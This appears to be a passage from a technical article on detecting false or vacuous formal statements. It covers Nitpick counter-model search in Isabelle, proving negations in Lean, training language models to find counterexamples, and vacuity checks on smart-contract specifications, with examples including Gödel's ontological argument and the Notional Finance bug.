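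Nitpick also simplifies the problem before passing it to Kodkod. For example, `map f xs` applies the function f to every element of the list xs, so a general encoding of `map` has to cover every possible f. If the conjecture only uses `map` with the successor function, which adds 1, Nitpick creates a version of `map` for that function alone. According to Blanchette and Nipkow, this divides the number of variables needed for `map` by the number of functions from the numbers to themselves, which is ten billion for ten numbers.

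A conjecture with several arbitrary types also takes more work to check, because each type can have a different size. With three types and sizes up to 10, there are 1,000 combinations. But many statements are monotonic, meaning that if they fail for some combination of sizes, they also fail for all larger ones. For these, Nitpick needs to check only the combination in which every type has size 10. The statement "this type has exactly three elements" isn't monotonic, because it fails for two elements but holds for three. In six Isabelle theories, the better of two automatic methods recognized between 65% and 100% of the theorems as monotonic, depending on the theory.

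### Numbers, lists and recursive definitions

No finite set contains all the natural numbers, so Nitpick keeps only 0 to K − 1 for some K and treats every larger number as undefined. The successor of K − 1 is therefore undefined, and a comparison involving an undefined number can evaluate to "unknown".

Suppose the claim is that every natural number is below 5. If K is 10, the number 5 refutes it, regardless of the numbers left out. If K is 4, the claim holds for 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the result is unknown. The result can never be "true", because Nitpick doesn't check the numbers left out.

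For lists, Nitpick chooses how many there are and lets the solver decide which ones. The only restriction is that if the search includes a list, it must also include what remains after removing the first element. Blanchette and Nipkow give two possible sets of four lists:

- [], [a₁], [a₂], [a₃]
- [], [a₂], [a₃, a₂], [a₁, a₃, a₂]

The second set reaches length three without including every shorter list, whereas Quickcheck's exhaustive mode would have to go through them.

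For a recursive function, Nitpick uses the equations that the user wrote. Paulson and colleagues use the false claim rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys as an example, where rev reverses a list and @ joins two lists. With xs = [a₁] and ys = [a₂], the left side is [a₂, a₁] and the right side is [a₁, a₂]. Five lists are enough for this counterexample: the empty list, [a₁], [a₂], [a₁, a₂] and [a₂, a₁].

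Inductive predicates need more care. Isabelle lets an author define such a predicate by rules, and it then holds only where the rules make it hold. Isabelle's *Theory Manual_Nits*, a file of examples with the verdicts Nitpick should return, defines odd numbers by two rules:

- 1 is odd.
- If m is odd and n is even, then m + n is odd.

These rules suggest an equation: x is odd exactly when x = 1 or x is the sum of an odd m and an even n. However, a predicate true of every number also satisfies this equation, because x = x + 0 and 0 is even. If Nitpick used only the equation, it could report a spurious counterexample to the true claim that 2 is not odd.

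If a counterexample depends on some number not being odd, Nitpick only has to find any solution of the equation that excludes the number, because the real predicate is the smallest solution and so excludes it too. If a counterexample depends on some number being odd, Nitpick requires this to be derivable from the rules within k rounds, and raises k if the search fails.

The example file uses the definition to test the claim that if n is odd, so is n − 2. According to the file, Nitpick should find a genuine counterexample using only four natural numbers. The claim fails for n = 1 because 1 is odd by the first rule, but subtraction stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0, which is even.

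Each extra round makes the SAT problem larger. Nitpick can skip the rounds if Isabelle's termination prover shows that the recursion in the rules terminates, since the equation then has only one solution. Blanchette and Nipkow estimate that this works for about half of the inductive predicates used in practice. It generally fails for predicates that describe how a system moves from one state to the next.

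### Two wrong definitions

Blanchette and Nipkow tried Nitpick on typing rules meant to keep a program's private variables secret. A command has type High if it changes only private variables. They planted an error in the rule for running one command after another, so that it checked only the first command. They then used Nitpick to search for a counterexample to the theorem that High commands leave public variables unchanged. Nitpick returned a program whose first command does nothing and whose second changes a public variable from false to true. The faulty rule gave this program type High.

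They also tested the hotel key-card system described above. Nitpick found the attack within seconds, but only after they had restricted the search to one room and two guests. That restriction did not hide this flaw, but it would hide any flaw that needs a second room. The counterexample was also hard to interpret at first, because it showed only the final state, with both guests in the room. To see how the guests got there, a user has to have Nitpick display the states it treated as reachable after each round.

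### What the verdicts mean

A genuine counterexample shows that the statement is false, regardless of what lies outside the finite part that Nitpick searched. Blanchette and Nipkow sketch a proof that their basic translation guarantees this. However, Nitpick doesn't produce a proof that Isabelle can check, so a bug in the tool could still cause a false alarm.

For some false statements about infinite types, Nitpick can't confirm a counterexample. Refuting "there is a largest natural number", for example, requires showing that every natural number has a larger one, and Nitpick can't confirm a claim about every natural number. The same problem arises when an assumption begins "for every natural number".

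In these cases, Nitpick falls back on a mode in which quantifiers range only over the numbers it kept. Any counterexample it then finds may be an artefact. With the numbers 0 to 9, for example, the true claim that every number has a larger one appears to fail at 9. Blanchette and Nipkow called such counterexamples "potential", and the Nitpick manual in Isabelle (2011) changed the term to "potentially spurious". A user can have Nitpick pass them to `auto`, one of Isabelle's proof tactics, which sometimes proves that they are genuine. The mode can also miss real errors. With the same ten numbers, the false claim that a largest number exists appears to hold, because 9 is the largest of them.

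A quasi genuine counterexample is genuine unless it contradicts an axiom that Nitpick left out or depends on an unsafe option. *Theory Manual_Nits* has an example with lazy lists, which may be infinite. In it, xs consists of a followed by xs itself, and ys consists of a followed by ys itself, so both are the infinite list a, a, a, … and must be equal. Nitpick normally enforces a condition that stops two different atoms from representing the same lazy list. The file lists a quasi genuine counterexample to xs = ys as the expected result when this condition is off, and no counterexample when it is on and sizes range from 1 to 5.

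Nitpick can fail to find a counterexample to a false statement, even when a small one exists. Stüber reported such a case on the Isabelle mailing list. The statement that the lazy list a, a differs from every list z is false, because z can be that same list, but Nitpick found no counterexample. It did find one after Stüber changed the list to a, b, although this more general statement includes the original as the case when b equals a.

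### False statements with no finite counter-model

Some false statements have no finite counter-model at all. One is the claim that every injective function from a type to itself is surjective, meaning that if a function never sends two elements to the same value, it reaches every element:

```isabelle
lemma "inj (f :: 'a ⇒ 'a) ⟶ surj f"
  nitpick
```

An injective function from a type with n elements to itself takes n different values, which must be all the elements. The claim that every injective function from a type to itself is surjective therefore holds at every size Nitpick can try, and more time or memory won't help it find a counterexample. But the claim fails on the natural numbers, where the successor function is injective and never returns 0.

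Naming the natural numbers in the statement doesn't solve the problem. Nitpick would have to compare all pairs of natural numbers, including those it left out, to confirm that the successor function is injective, and check every argument to confirm that the function never returns 0. At best, it could report a potentially spurious counterexample.

Authors often forget to assume that something is finite when they formalize a claim. If the claim is true for finite structures but false for some infinite ones, as here, a search through finite structures can't reveal the omission.

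Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to study logics of obligation that rank possible worlds from better to worse. In these logics, "B is obligatory, given A" means that B holds in all the best of the worlds where A holds. On one common definition, a world where A holds is among the best if no other such world is strictly better.

If worlds can be ranked in a cycle, B and not-B can both be obligatory given A even when A is possible, which violates a principle that seems obvious. Suppose A holds in three worlds, and the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. None of them is best, so "B holds in all the best worlds" and "not-B holds in all the best worlds" are both true because there are no best worlds. A finite search can find this counter-model because it needs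 only three worlds.

The natural repair is to require the ranking to be transitive, which rules out the cycle. Any finite collection of worlds then has a best one, so no finite counter-model remains. The statement is still false because there could be an infinite series of worlds, each better than the last. To hold, it also needs the limit assumption, which guarantees a best world whenever A is possible. An author who relied on Nitpick would probably stop after adding transitivity.

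Parent and Benzmüller encountered this difference between finite and infinite collections when they formalized Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", an argument from population ethics. They found that, with transitivity and this definition of "best", the argument's assumptions contradict each other only if the number of worlds is finite. Someone who looked only for finite models could wrongly conclude that the assumptions are inconsistent in general.

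### How many altered theorems the tools refuted

Blanchette and Nipkow had no large collection of false statements on which to compare Nitpick with Quickcheck and Refute. They made one by altering theorems from 20 Isabelle theories, a method that Stefan Berghofer and Nipkow had used to evaluate Quickcheck in 2004. They replaced constants with other constants and swapped arguments, then gave each tool ten seconds per statement. The text of their paper gives 3,200 as the number of altered theorems, but the table has 200 for each theory, or 4,000 in total. The table is probably right, since it lists 184 executable statements for one theory, and a total of 3,200 would allow only 160 per theory.

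The table below shows six of the theories and the totals. "Executable" statements are those Quickcheck could run. Numbers after a plus sign count additional counterexamples that the tool marked as potential.

| Theory | Executable, of 200 | Quickcheck | Refute | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 184 | 134 | 3 + 15 | 141 + 2 |
| Sets | 25 | 17 | 149 + 0 | 151 + 0 |
| Huffman coding | 160 | 84 | 1 + 45 | 119 + 2 |
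| Maclaurin series | 62 | 43 | 0 + 0 | 26 + 7 |
| Arrow's voting theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 + 126 | 139 + 2 |
| Ordinal numbers | 66 | 0 | 10 + 3 | 12 + 0 |
| All 20 theories | 1,127 of 4,000 | 664 | 989 + 561 | 2,166 + 154 |

Overall, Nitpick gave genuine counterexamples for 54% of the statements, Refute for 25% and Quickcheck for 17%. Quickcheck's share was low mostly because it couldn't run many of the statements. It refuted 59% of those it could run. Refute did nearly as well as Nitpick on sets but almost never gave a genuine counterexample for division or Huffman coding. It marked every counterexample that involved an infinite type as potential, because it handled such types unsoundly.

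Blanchette and Nipkow don't report how far the tools' results overlapped, but the counts for each theory show that at least 549 statements received a genuine counterexample from Nitpick alone. In the theory of Maclaurin series, which is about real functions, Quickcheck refuted at least ten statements for which Nitpick reported nothing. Nitpick's user's guide, *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), also covers rational and real numbers. But a small set of numbers seldom contains the sums and products of its members, which probably explains Nitpick's weak results in the Maclaurin theory.

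Nitpick's lead over Quickcheck may be smaller today, because the comparison used a version of Quickcheck that tested only random values. Bulwahn later added exhaustive testing and narrowing.

The alterations also differ from the mistakes people make, because none of the alterations removed an assumption. A swapped constant often makes a statement fail almost everywhere, whereas a missing assumption may matter only in a few unusual structures. The 54% therefore probably overestimates how often Nitpick would catch a forgotten assumption.

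Nitpick has also exposed errors in theorem provers. In a preliminary run on TPTP, a library of problems for automated theorem provers, it disproved 293 of 2,729 formulas, compared with 214 for Refute. Most of the formulas were true, so neither tool could have disproved many more. The provers TPS or LEO-II had supposedly proved five of the formulas that Nitpick disproved, and the counterexamples revealed two bugs in TPS and one in LEO-II.

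### Nunchaku and Lean

Jasmin Blanchette and Simon Cruanes designed Nunchaku as Nitpick's successor, and Blanchette lists both tools on his research page. Nunchaku is a separate program, so other proof assistants can use it too, and it can send a problem to several solvers, including Kodkod.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic also uses a SAT solver and prints a counterexample if it finds one. It handles only statements about Booleans and integers with a fixed number of bits, so it can't vary the size of an arbitrary type as Nitpick does.

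A Lean user can imitate one step of Nitpick's search by replacing an arbitrary type with `Fin 3`, which has exactly three elements. Lean can decide "for all" and "there exists" over this type by checking each element, so a statement that was impossible to test may become testable. For the claim that reflexive and symmetric relations are transitive, the user could supply the relation from the table above and let Lean check that it is a counterexample. The choice of size matters because no relation on `Fin 2` is a counterexample to this claim.

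## Proving the negation of a suspect statement

Sampling and finite models both miss some false statements, such as the earlier claims that no real x satisfies x² = 2 and that every injective function from a type to itself is surjective. Yet both claims are easy to disprove, since a proof can name √2 or the successor function and reason about it without running anything. When the other tools find nothing, an author can therefore ask a theorem prover to prove the statement's negation. For the second claim, this takes three lines of Lean:

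```lean
example : ¬ ∀ (α : Type) (f : α → α),
    Function.Injective f → Function.Surjective f := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h ℕ Nat.succ Nat.succ_injective 0
  exact Nat.succ_ne_zero n hn
```

The proof assumes the claim and applies it to the successor function on the natural numbers. This gives an n whose successor is 0, and the last line completes the proof using the fact that no such n exists.

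Language models can now write many such proofs. They make mistakes, but Lean checks each proof, so those mistakes can't make a true statement appear false if the negation is stated correctly.

### Negating the whole statement

Suppose an author wants to state that a non-negative real number is at least 1 if its square is, but forgets "non-negative":

```lean
theorem claim (x : ℝ) (h : 1 ≤ x ^ 2) : 1 ≤ x := by
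  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The parameter x and the hypothesis h stand before the colon, but they are part of the claim, which is "for every real x, if 1 ≤ x², then 1 ≤ x". The negation has to deny all of this, so both move inside it:

```lean
theorem claim_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 1 ≤ x ^ 2 → 1 ≤ x := by
  intro h
  have := h (-1) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at this
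```

The proof applies the claim to x = −1. The tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, confirms that 1 ≤ (−1)² and then that 1 ≤ −1 is false. In general, denying "every x that satisfies H also satisfies C" amounts to asserting that some x satisfies H and not C:

¬ ∀x (H(x) → C(x)) ⟺ ∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)).

It is tempting to leave x and h where they are and negate only the conclusion:

```lean
theorem wrong_negation (x : ℝ) (h : 1 ≤ x ^ 2) : ¬ 1 ≤ x := by
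  sorry
```

Negating only the conclusion of "every real number whose square is at least 1 is itself at least 1" gives "no real number whose square is at least 1 is itself at least 1", which is false for x = 2. The original claim is also false, for x = -2, so a prover will fail to prove either statement, and the author may wrongly conclude that the problem is just hard.

Negating only the conclusion can also make a true statement look false. If the hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a prover can prove both the original theorem and the version with the negated conclusion. A proof of the second version refutes the original only if some values satisfy all the hypotheses.

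Parameters declared outside the theorem are easy to overlook. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of algebra exercises, about the symmetries of a regular polygon. The Lean file declares the number of sides, n, on a separate line above the theorem. Lean adds n to the theorem automatically, so n has to move inside the negation as well. Otherwise the negation becomes "the claim fails for every n" instead of "the claim fails for some n".

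### Four primes that should add up to 190

In Ax-Prover, general-purpose language models write Lean proofs using tools that search Lean's library and check each step. Breen and colleagues tried it on problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 competition problems. They report that a model translated 80.7% of the collection into Lean, although their appendix gives 19.7%, which is probably the share translated by people.

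One of the problems concerns four natural numbers and makes these assumptions:

- Each number is prime and less than 100.
- No two of the numbers are equal.
- Each number is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9.

The only primes in the list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so these must be the four numbers. Their sum is 17, but the conclusion is that they add up to 190.

Ax-Prover's plan for the proof began: "This theorem has contradictory premises: the sum must be 17, not 190." The sum must be 17, but the premises are not contradictory, since 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy all of them. If they had been contradictory, the theorem would have been vacuously true, and Ax-Prover could have proved it.

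Breen and colleagues then negated the conclusion, left the hypotheses in place, and had Ax-Prover prove the result. They took this as proof that the original theorem was unprovable. Their conclusion is correct, but the proof alone doesn't establish it, because they negated only the conclusion. A full disproof also needs four numbers that satisfy the hypotheses. The version below supplies them. It writes the conditions as lists and omits the bound of 100, which the third condition makes redundant:

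```lean
example : ¬ ∀ p q r s : ℕ,
    p.Prime → q.Prime → r.Prime → s.Prime →
    [p, q, r, s].Nodup →
    (∀ x ∈ [p, q, r, s], x ∈ [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9]) →
    p + q + r + s = 190 := by
  intro h
  have := h 2 3 5 7 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
    (by norm_num) (by norm_num) (by decide) (by decide)
  omega
```

`Nodup` means a list has no duplicates. The proof applies the claim to 2, 3, 5 and 7, shows that they satisfy the six hypotheses, and derives 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 190, which `omega` refutes.

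Judging by the numbers, the original problem probably asked for four two-digit primes that together use each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 once. A two-digit prime can't end in an even digit or in 5, so the last digits must be 1, 3, 7 and 9 and the first digits 2, 4, 5 and 6. The sum is then 10 · 17 + 20 = 190, as with 23, 41, 59 and 67. If so, the translation applied a condition on the primes' digits to the primes themselves.

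### What recent systems do with a disproof

Some developers use negations to train provers. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes complete Lean proofs. When the model fails on a hard problem, a Lean tactic extracts the unfinished steps from the attempt and turns each into a separate statement with its own hypotheses. Some of these steps may be false, so Lin and colleagues add both each statement and its negation to the training problems. They also have a language model screen newly invented problems, and they add the negations of those it judges incorrect.

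Disproofs can also show which statements need rewriting. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into more than 4,000 Lean definitions and theorems. If the agents get stuck on a proof, for example because several of them report that the theorem seems false, the pipeline tries to prove the theorem's negation. If it succeeds, the agents stop trying to prove the theorem, and the pipeline sends it to a review that looks for the cause of the error. Feng and colleagues count a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, but they revert a proved statement that departs from the textbook.

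The repair can introduce a new error. An agent can always eliminate a counterexample by adding a hypothesis that excludes it, but the theorem may then cover fewer cases than the textbook's version. Feng and colleagues call this "silent strengthening", although the added hypothesis weakens the claim. Their pipeline checks for it after each repair.

The pipeline's early checks missed at least one serious error, in a rule for proving that a property P holds of everything. The rule allows this conclusion from a proof that P holds of y, provided y is arbitrary. The textbook gives this condition at the very end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, the rule turns the trivial "if P holds of y, then P holds of y" into "if P holds of y, then P holds of everything". Agents later got stuck on a theorem that depended on this rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or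 the definition was wrong, so a human expert had to trace the problem to the rule.

In *h1*, a system that Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built at Meta, a model works on a Lean file until an external validator accepts its submission or the budget runs out. If the model concludes that the statement is false, it has to submit a disproof that passes the validator's check, because declaring the statement false doesn't end the run. The validator accepts disproofs only where the set-up supports them.

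Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures in Lean. It settled eight. It also found short disproofs of several other statements that turned out to be misformalized, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Most have since been corrected. If a model can refute a famous conjecture in a few lines, the formal statement is probably wrong, but someone still has to check, because an open conjecture may itself be false.

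### Training a model to find counterexamples

Most training data for language-model provers consists of true theorems. To train a model on counterexamples, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, take true theorems and drop one hypothesis at a time. A theorem with two hypotheses has the form

∀x (H₁(x) → H₂(x) → C(x)).

If H₁ is dropped, a counterexample is an x that satisfies H₂ but not C, so the model has to prove

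∃x (H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x)).

In the earlier example, H₁ is 0 ≤ x, H₂ is 1 ≤ x², and C is 1 ≤ x.

Dropping a hypothesis from a theorem doesn't always make the statement false, because the theorem may not need that hypothesis. Li and colleagues first remove any hypothesis that the known proof doesn't use, but a different proof might not need some of the remaining ones. From 321,929 theorems they produced 575,039 candidate problems, some of which may have no solution.

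Two models then work on each problem. The first, with 8 billion parameters, reads the target and proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, such as x = −1. The second, with 7 billion, receives the target and the proposal and writes a Lean proof:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 ≤ x ^ 2 ∧ ¬ 1 ≤ x :=
  ⟨-1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The brackets contain the proposed number, a proof that it satisfies the remaining hypothesis, and a proof that it violates the conclusion. Lean checks all three, and the models train on the attempts that succeed.

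Early in training, models fail on most hard problems and learn nothing from them, so Li and colleagues give partial credit. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A proof that some x violates H₁ therefore earns a fifth of the reward, even if the main proof fails. With partial credit, the models solved about 49% of the validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% without it.

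However, the reward isn't fully reliable, because Lean checks that some counterexample exists but not that the proof uses the one the first model proposed. The first model can therefore be rewarded for a bad proposal if the second model finds a better one.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the trained models and by the best existing model they were compared with. In the columns for nine attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The percentages in the last three rows come from the counts of solved problems that Li and colleagues report.

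| Problems | Best existing model, one attempt | Trained models, one attempt | Best existing model, nine attempts | Trained models, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 theorems with a dropped hypothesis | 25.4% | 49.8% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| 1,058 problems from books of counterexamples | 12.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 28.5% |
| 3,000 steps from attempted proofs | 4.8% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 3,000 faulty translations | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

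The trained models did best on the kind of problem they had trained on. In the last row, which is closest to the task of finding misformalizations, they disproved only about one statement in ten. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks contain inaccuracies, so some of the remaining statements may not be false. The trained models are small, and the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, so larger current models would probably do better.

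Most of the improvement came from writing better proofs. Before training, the two models solved 26.2% of the theorems with a dropped hypothesis on their first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 30.9%, and training only the one that writes proofs raised it to 47.2%.

Li and colleagues also had to correct a mistake in their own negation. Their example concerns a sequence of integers x(1), x(2) and so on. To get each term from the fifth onwards, one adds the terms one and three places back and subtracts those two and four places back. The sequence has x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375, so x(14) = x(13) + 103. The original theorem states that if x(13) ≠ 420, then x(14) ≠ 523. Without the hypothesis about x(13), a counterexample needs x(14) = 523, but an earlier draft had x(14) ≠ 523 because it dropped the hypothesis without negating the conclusion.

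A model answered the faulty version with a sequence in which x(13) = −103 and x(14) = 0. This sequence meets the draft's target, but it satisfies the theorem's conclusion and so isn't a counterexample. The corrected paper gives a real counterexample, which repeats every ten terms and has x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523. Li and colleagues don't state whether the faulty target affected their training data, or whether they repeated the experiments after the correction. If the faulty target did affect the data, the reported pass rates may partly reflect an easier task.

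### Interpreting a success or a failure

A proof of the full negation shows that the statement is false as written, but it does not show whether the error is in the translation, a definition or the original claim.

A counterexample often helps the author determine whether the translation or the original claim is wrong, because the author can try the same values in the informal claim. For example, x = −1 refutes the Lean version of the claim about squares, but the English version covers only non-negative numbers, so the translation is at fault. If the values also refute the informal claim, the original is wrong. Some proofs show that a counterexample exists without giving one, and then the author has to look for the cause in the steps of the proof.

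If the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the author learns little. The statement may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find. Failure can still be a reason to reread the statement, especially if a machine translated it. Lin and colleagues report that when people checked a sample of unsolved problems from an older training set, over 80% were misformalized. That figure reflects the poor quality of the set, and in a carefully checked collection most unsolved problems may just be difficult.

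## Checking that the hypotheses can be satisfied

None of the searches described so far can expose a vacuous statement. Suppose an author wants to formalize the claim that every number strictly between 0 and 1 is greater than its square, but declares x as a natural number instead of a real one:

```lean
theorem square_lt (x : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x) (h₁ : x < 1) : x ^ 2 < x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the hypotheses contradict each other. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which can be proved only from contradictory hypotheses, and `omega` proves it from h₀ and h₁. Lean accepts the theorem, and it would accept the same two lines as a proof of any other conclusion, such as x² = 37.

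A counterexample has to satisfy the hypotheses, so a vacuous statement has none. Plausible discards every sample, Nitpick finds no counter-model at any size, and nobody can prove the negation because the statement is true. The author therefore has to test the hypotheses separately.

### Five checks on the hypotheses

The simplest check is to give one concrete input that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the corrected version, with real numbers, one half will do:

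```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ x < 1 :=
  ⟨1 / 2, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The same input has to satisfy every hypothesis. In the faulty version, 5 satisfies the first and 0 satisfies the second, but no number satisfies both. Certora is a company that verifies smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain. Its *Checking Specifications* notes that vacuity in practice often comes from a combination of requirements.

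If no example comes to mind, Nitpick can look for one. With its `satisfy` option, it searches for an interpretation that makes a statement true instead of false, so the author enters the hypotheses alone:

```isabelle
lemma "(∀x. ¬ r x x) ∧ (∀x y z. r x y ∧ r y z ⟶ r x z)
       ∧ (∀x. ∃y. r x y)"
  nitpick [satisfy]
```

These hypotheses describe a strict ordering in which every element has another one after it. The natural numbers, ordered by <, satisfy all three hypotheses, but Nitpick can't find a model because every finite strict ordering has an element with nothing after it.

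A run of Plausible also provides evidence that the hypotheses can be satisfied, because it can complete its tests only if some samples satisfy them. If it gives up in every round, suitable values may still exist. For example, it would almost certainly give up on the hypothesis n² = 10¹², which holds for n = 1,000,000.

The author can also try to prove `False` from the hypotheses:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x) (h₁ : x < 1) : False := by
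  omega
```

This means that no input satisfies the hypotheses, which is the negation of the first check's goal. One of the two must be true, and a prover can attempt both.

Finally, an author who already has a proof can replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and rerun the proof unchanged. The proof of `square_lt` still passes because it never uses the conclusion. This check takes almost no effort, but it can miss contradictory hypotheses. For example, a proof that begins by rewriting the conclusion may break when the conclusion changes.

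| Check | What a success proves | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give a satisfying input | The hypotheses can hold together | Whether a less obvious input exists |
| Ask Nitpick for a model | The same, if the model is genuine | Whether a larger or infinite model exists |
| Run Plausible | The same, if it completes a test or finds a counterexample | Whether suitable inputs are rare or impossible |
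| Prove `False` | The hypotheses can never hold together | Whether a proof exists that the prover missed |
| Rerun the proof with `False` as its conclusion | The hypotheses can never hold together | Whether a different proof of `False` would work |

Contradictory hypotheses are sometimes intentional. The theorem that no rational number squares to 2 assumes that x is rational and x² = 2, and its conclusion is `False`. In other cases nobody knows whether the hypotheses can hold. Mathematicians have proved that every odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) is greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, but they don't know whether any exist.

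### Contradictions that come from the program

When the statement is about a program, the program's behaviour can make the hypotheses impossible to satisfy. In Certora's specification language, a rule has `require` lines for its hypotheses, calls to the contract, and `assert` lines for its conclusion. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* describes a check in which the tool tries to prove each rule a second time, with the assertions removed and `assert false` added at the end. If this version also passes, no input reaches the end of the rule, and the first success was meaningless. If it fails, at least one input reaches the end.

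Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example in which the contradiction is hard to see. The rule requires that a recipient's balance is zero and that an amount is positive, calls `deposit` and `transfer`, and then asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same variable `e`, which records, among other things, how much currency the caller sends. `deposit` fails if this is zero and `transfer` fails if it isn't, so no run gets past both calls and the assertion is never tested.

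The two `require` lines are easy to satisfy on their own, so an author who checked only those would wrongly conclude that the rule was sound. The check has to include everything that happens before the assertion.

Users also have to ask for the check. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that the company's verifier marks vacuous rules as verified by default.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An inconsistency in a set of axioms is more serious than one in a single theorem's hypotheses, because it makes every theorem that relies on the axioms vacuous. A well-known example is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which began to circulate in the early 1970s. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized it for automated provers in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014).

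The argument concerns "positive" properties, which it doesn't define but constrains with axioms. In the version by the logician Dana Scott, these are:

- For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the second is also positive.
- Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
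- Necessary existence is positive.

An individual has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. Scott defines an essence of x as a property that x has and that necessarily implies every other property of x. Gödel's manuscript left out the condition that x has the property.

Nitpick found a model of Scott's axioms, so they are consistent. A model small enough to check by hand has one possible world and one individual, g. Properties then differ only in whether g has them, so there are two, "true of g" and "false of g". Only the first is positive. Being God-like is true of g, because g has the only positive property. The only essence of g is the property true of it, and g has that property, so g has necessary existence. Being God-like and necessary existence are therefore both positive, and all five axioms hold.

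With Gödel's definition, the axioms are inconsistent. The automated prover LEO-II discovered this in 2013, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explained the contradiction in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016). They had to reconstruct LEO-II's proof in Isabelle, which took considerable time. The contradiction itself is short:

1. Nothing can have the property "differs from itself", so this property implies every other property. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of everything.
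2. Anything with necessary existence would therefore require that something differ from itself, so nothing can have necessary existence.
3. But every positive property must be possible. An impossible property implies everything, so if it were positive, every property and its negation would be positive too, which violates the first axiom.
4. Necessary existence is positive, so it must be possible, which contradicts step 2.

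These axioms are inconsistent, so one can prove from them both that God exists and that God doesn't. People had studied the argument for about four decades without noticing the contradiction, and a search for counterexamples to its conclusion would have found none.

The provers also confirmed that Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, which most philosophers would reject. Nitpick's model shows that the axioms are consistent, but not that they express what their author meant. The unwanted consequence is easy to overlook in a model with only one possible world, because every truth there is trivially necessary.

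In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) describe using Isabelle's provers and model generators in a similar way to develop a formal theory of legal reasoning. They tried it on disputes over who owns a captured wild animal.

### The Notional Finance bug

The vulnerability that Notional Finance learned of in January 2022 shows what a badly constructed check can cost. Notional runs a lending platform on the Ethereum blockchain, where users borrow against collateral. Its contract kept a list of each account's active currencies and, for certain accounts, recorded one further "bitmap" currency separately. It counted collateral in both places. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* explains how an attacker could have exploited this:

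1. Enable the bitmap feature with one currency, such as ETH.
2. Deposit a second currency, such as DAI, which the contract adds to the list.
3. Switch the bitmap currency to DAI. The contract doesn't remove DAI from the list, so it now counts the deposit twice.

A deposit of 100 DAI would have counted as 200, so an attacker could have borrowed more than the collateral was worth. An outside researcher reported the flaw on 7 January, according to the *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* by Immunefi, which ran Notional's bug bounty programme. The researcher showed on a local copy of the blockchain that the attack could drain all 26.2 million DAI from Notional's DAI market. Notional disabled the function within an hour, and no user lost money. It paid the researcher $1 million and 100,000 of its own tokens, and fixed the flaw by stopping accounts from changing their bitmap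 currency.

Three audit firms had reviewed the affected code and missed the error. Notional says that the code had also undergone a formal check "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability", but that the check was badly constructed because of human error. Certora did the verification, which Notional's *Audits* lists under November 2021, two months before the report.

Goldweber and colleagues describe that part of the specification as vacuous, but the post-mortem they cite has "a tautological invariant" in its title. An invariant is a condition that should hold in every state the contract can reach, and a tautological one holds whatever the code does. If the title is accurate, the fault was in the conclusion, not in contradictory hypotheses, and the five checks above would probably have missed it.

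One can find a tautology by dropping the hypotheses and trying to prove the conclusion alone. Certora illustrates this with a rule about transferring money. The rule stores the receiver's balance after the transfer and asserts that the current balance is at most the stored one. The two are equal, so the assertion can't fail. The rule was presumably meant to use the balance from before the transfer, which it also stores but never uses. Replacing the assertion with `assert false` wouldn't reveal the mistake, because ordinary inputs reach the end of the rule.

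Even when a rule's hypotheses can be satisfied, its assertion may contain a condition that can't. Certora gives the example "if x < 0, then x ≥ 5", where x has a type that excludes negative numbers. Since x < 0 is never true, the verifier never has to establish x ≥ 5. Certora's tool catches such cases by testing the parts of an assertion separately. The company recommends starting with its basic checks, because the advanced ones also flag some correct rules.

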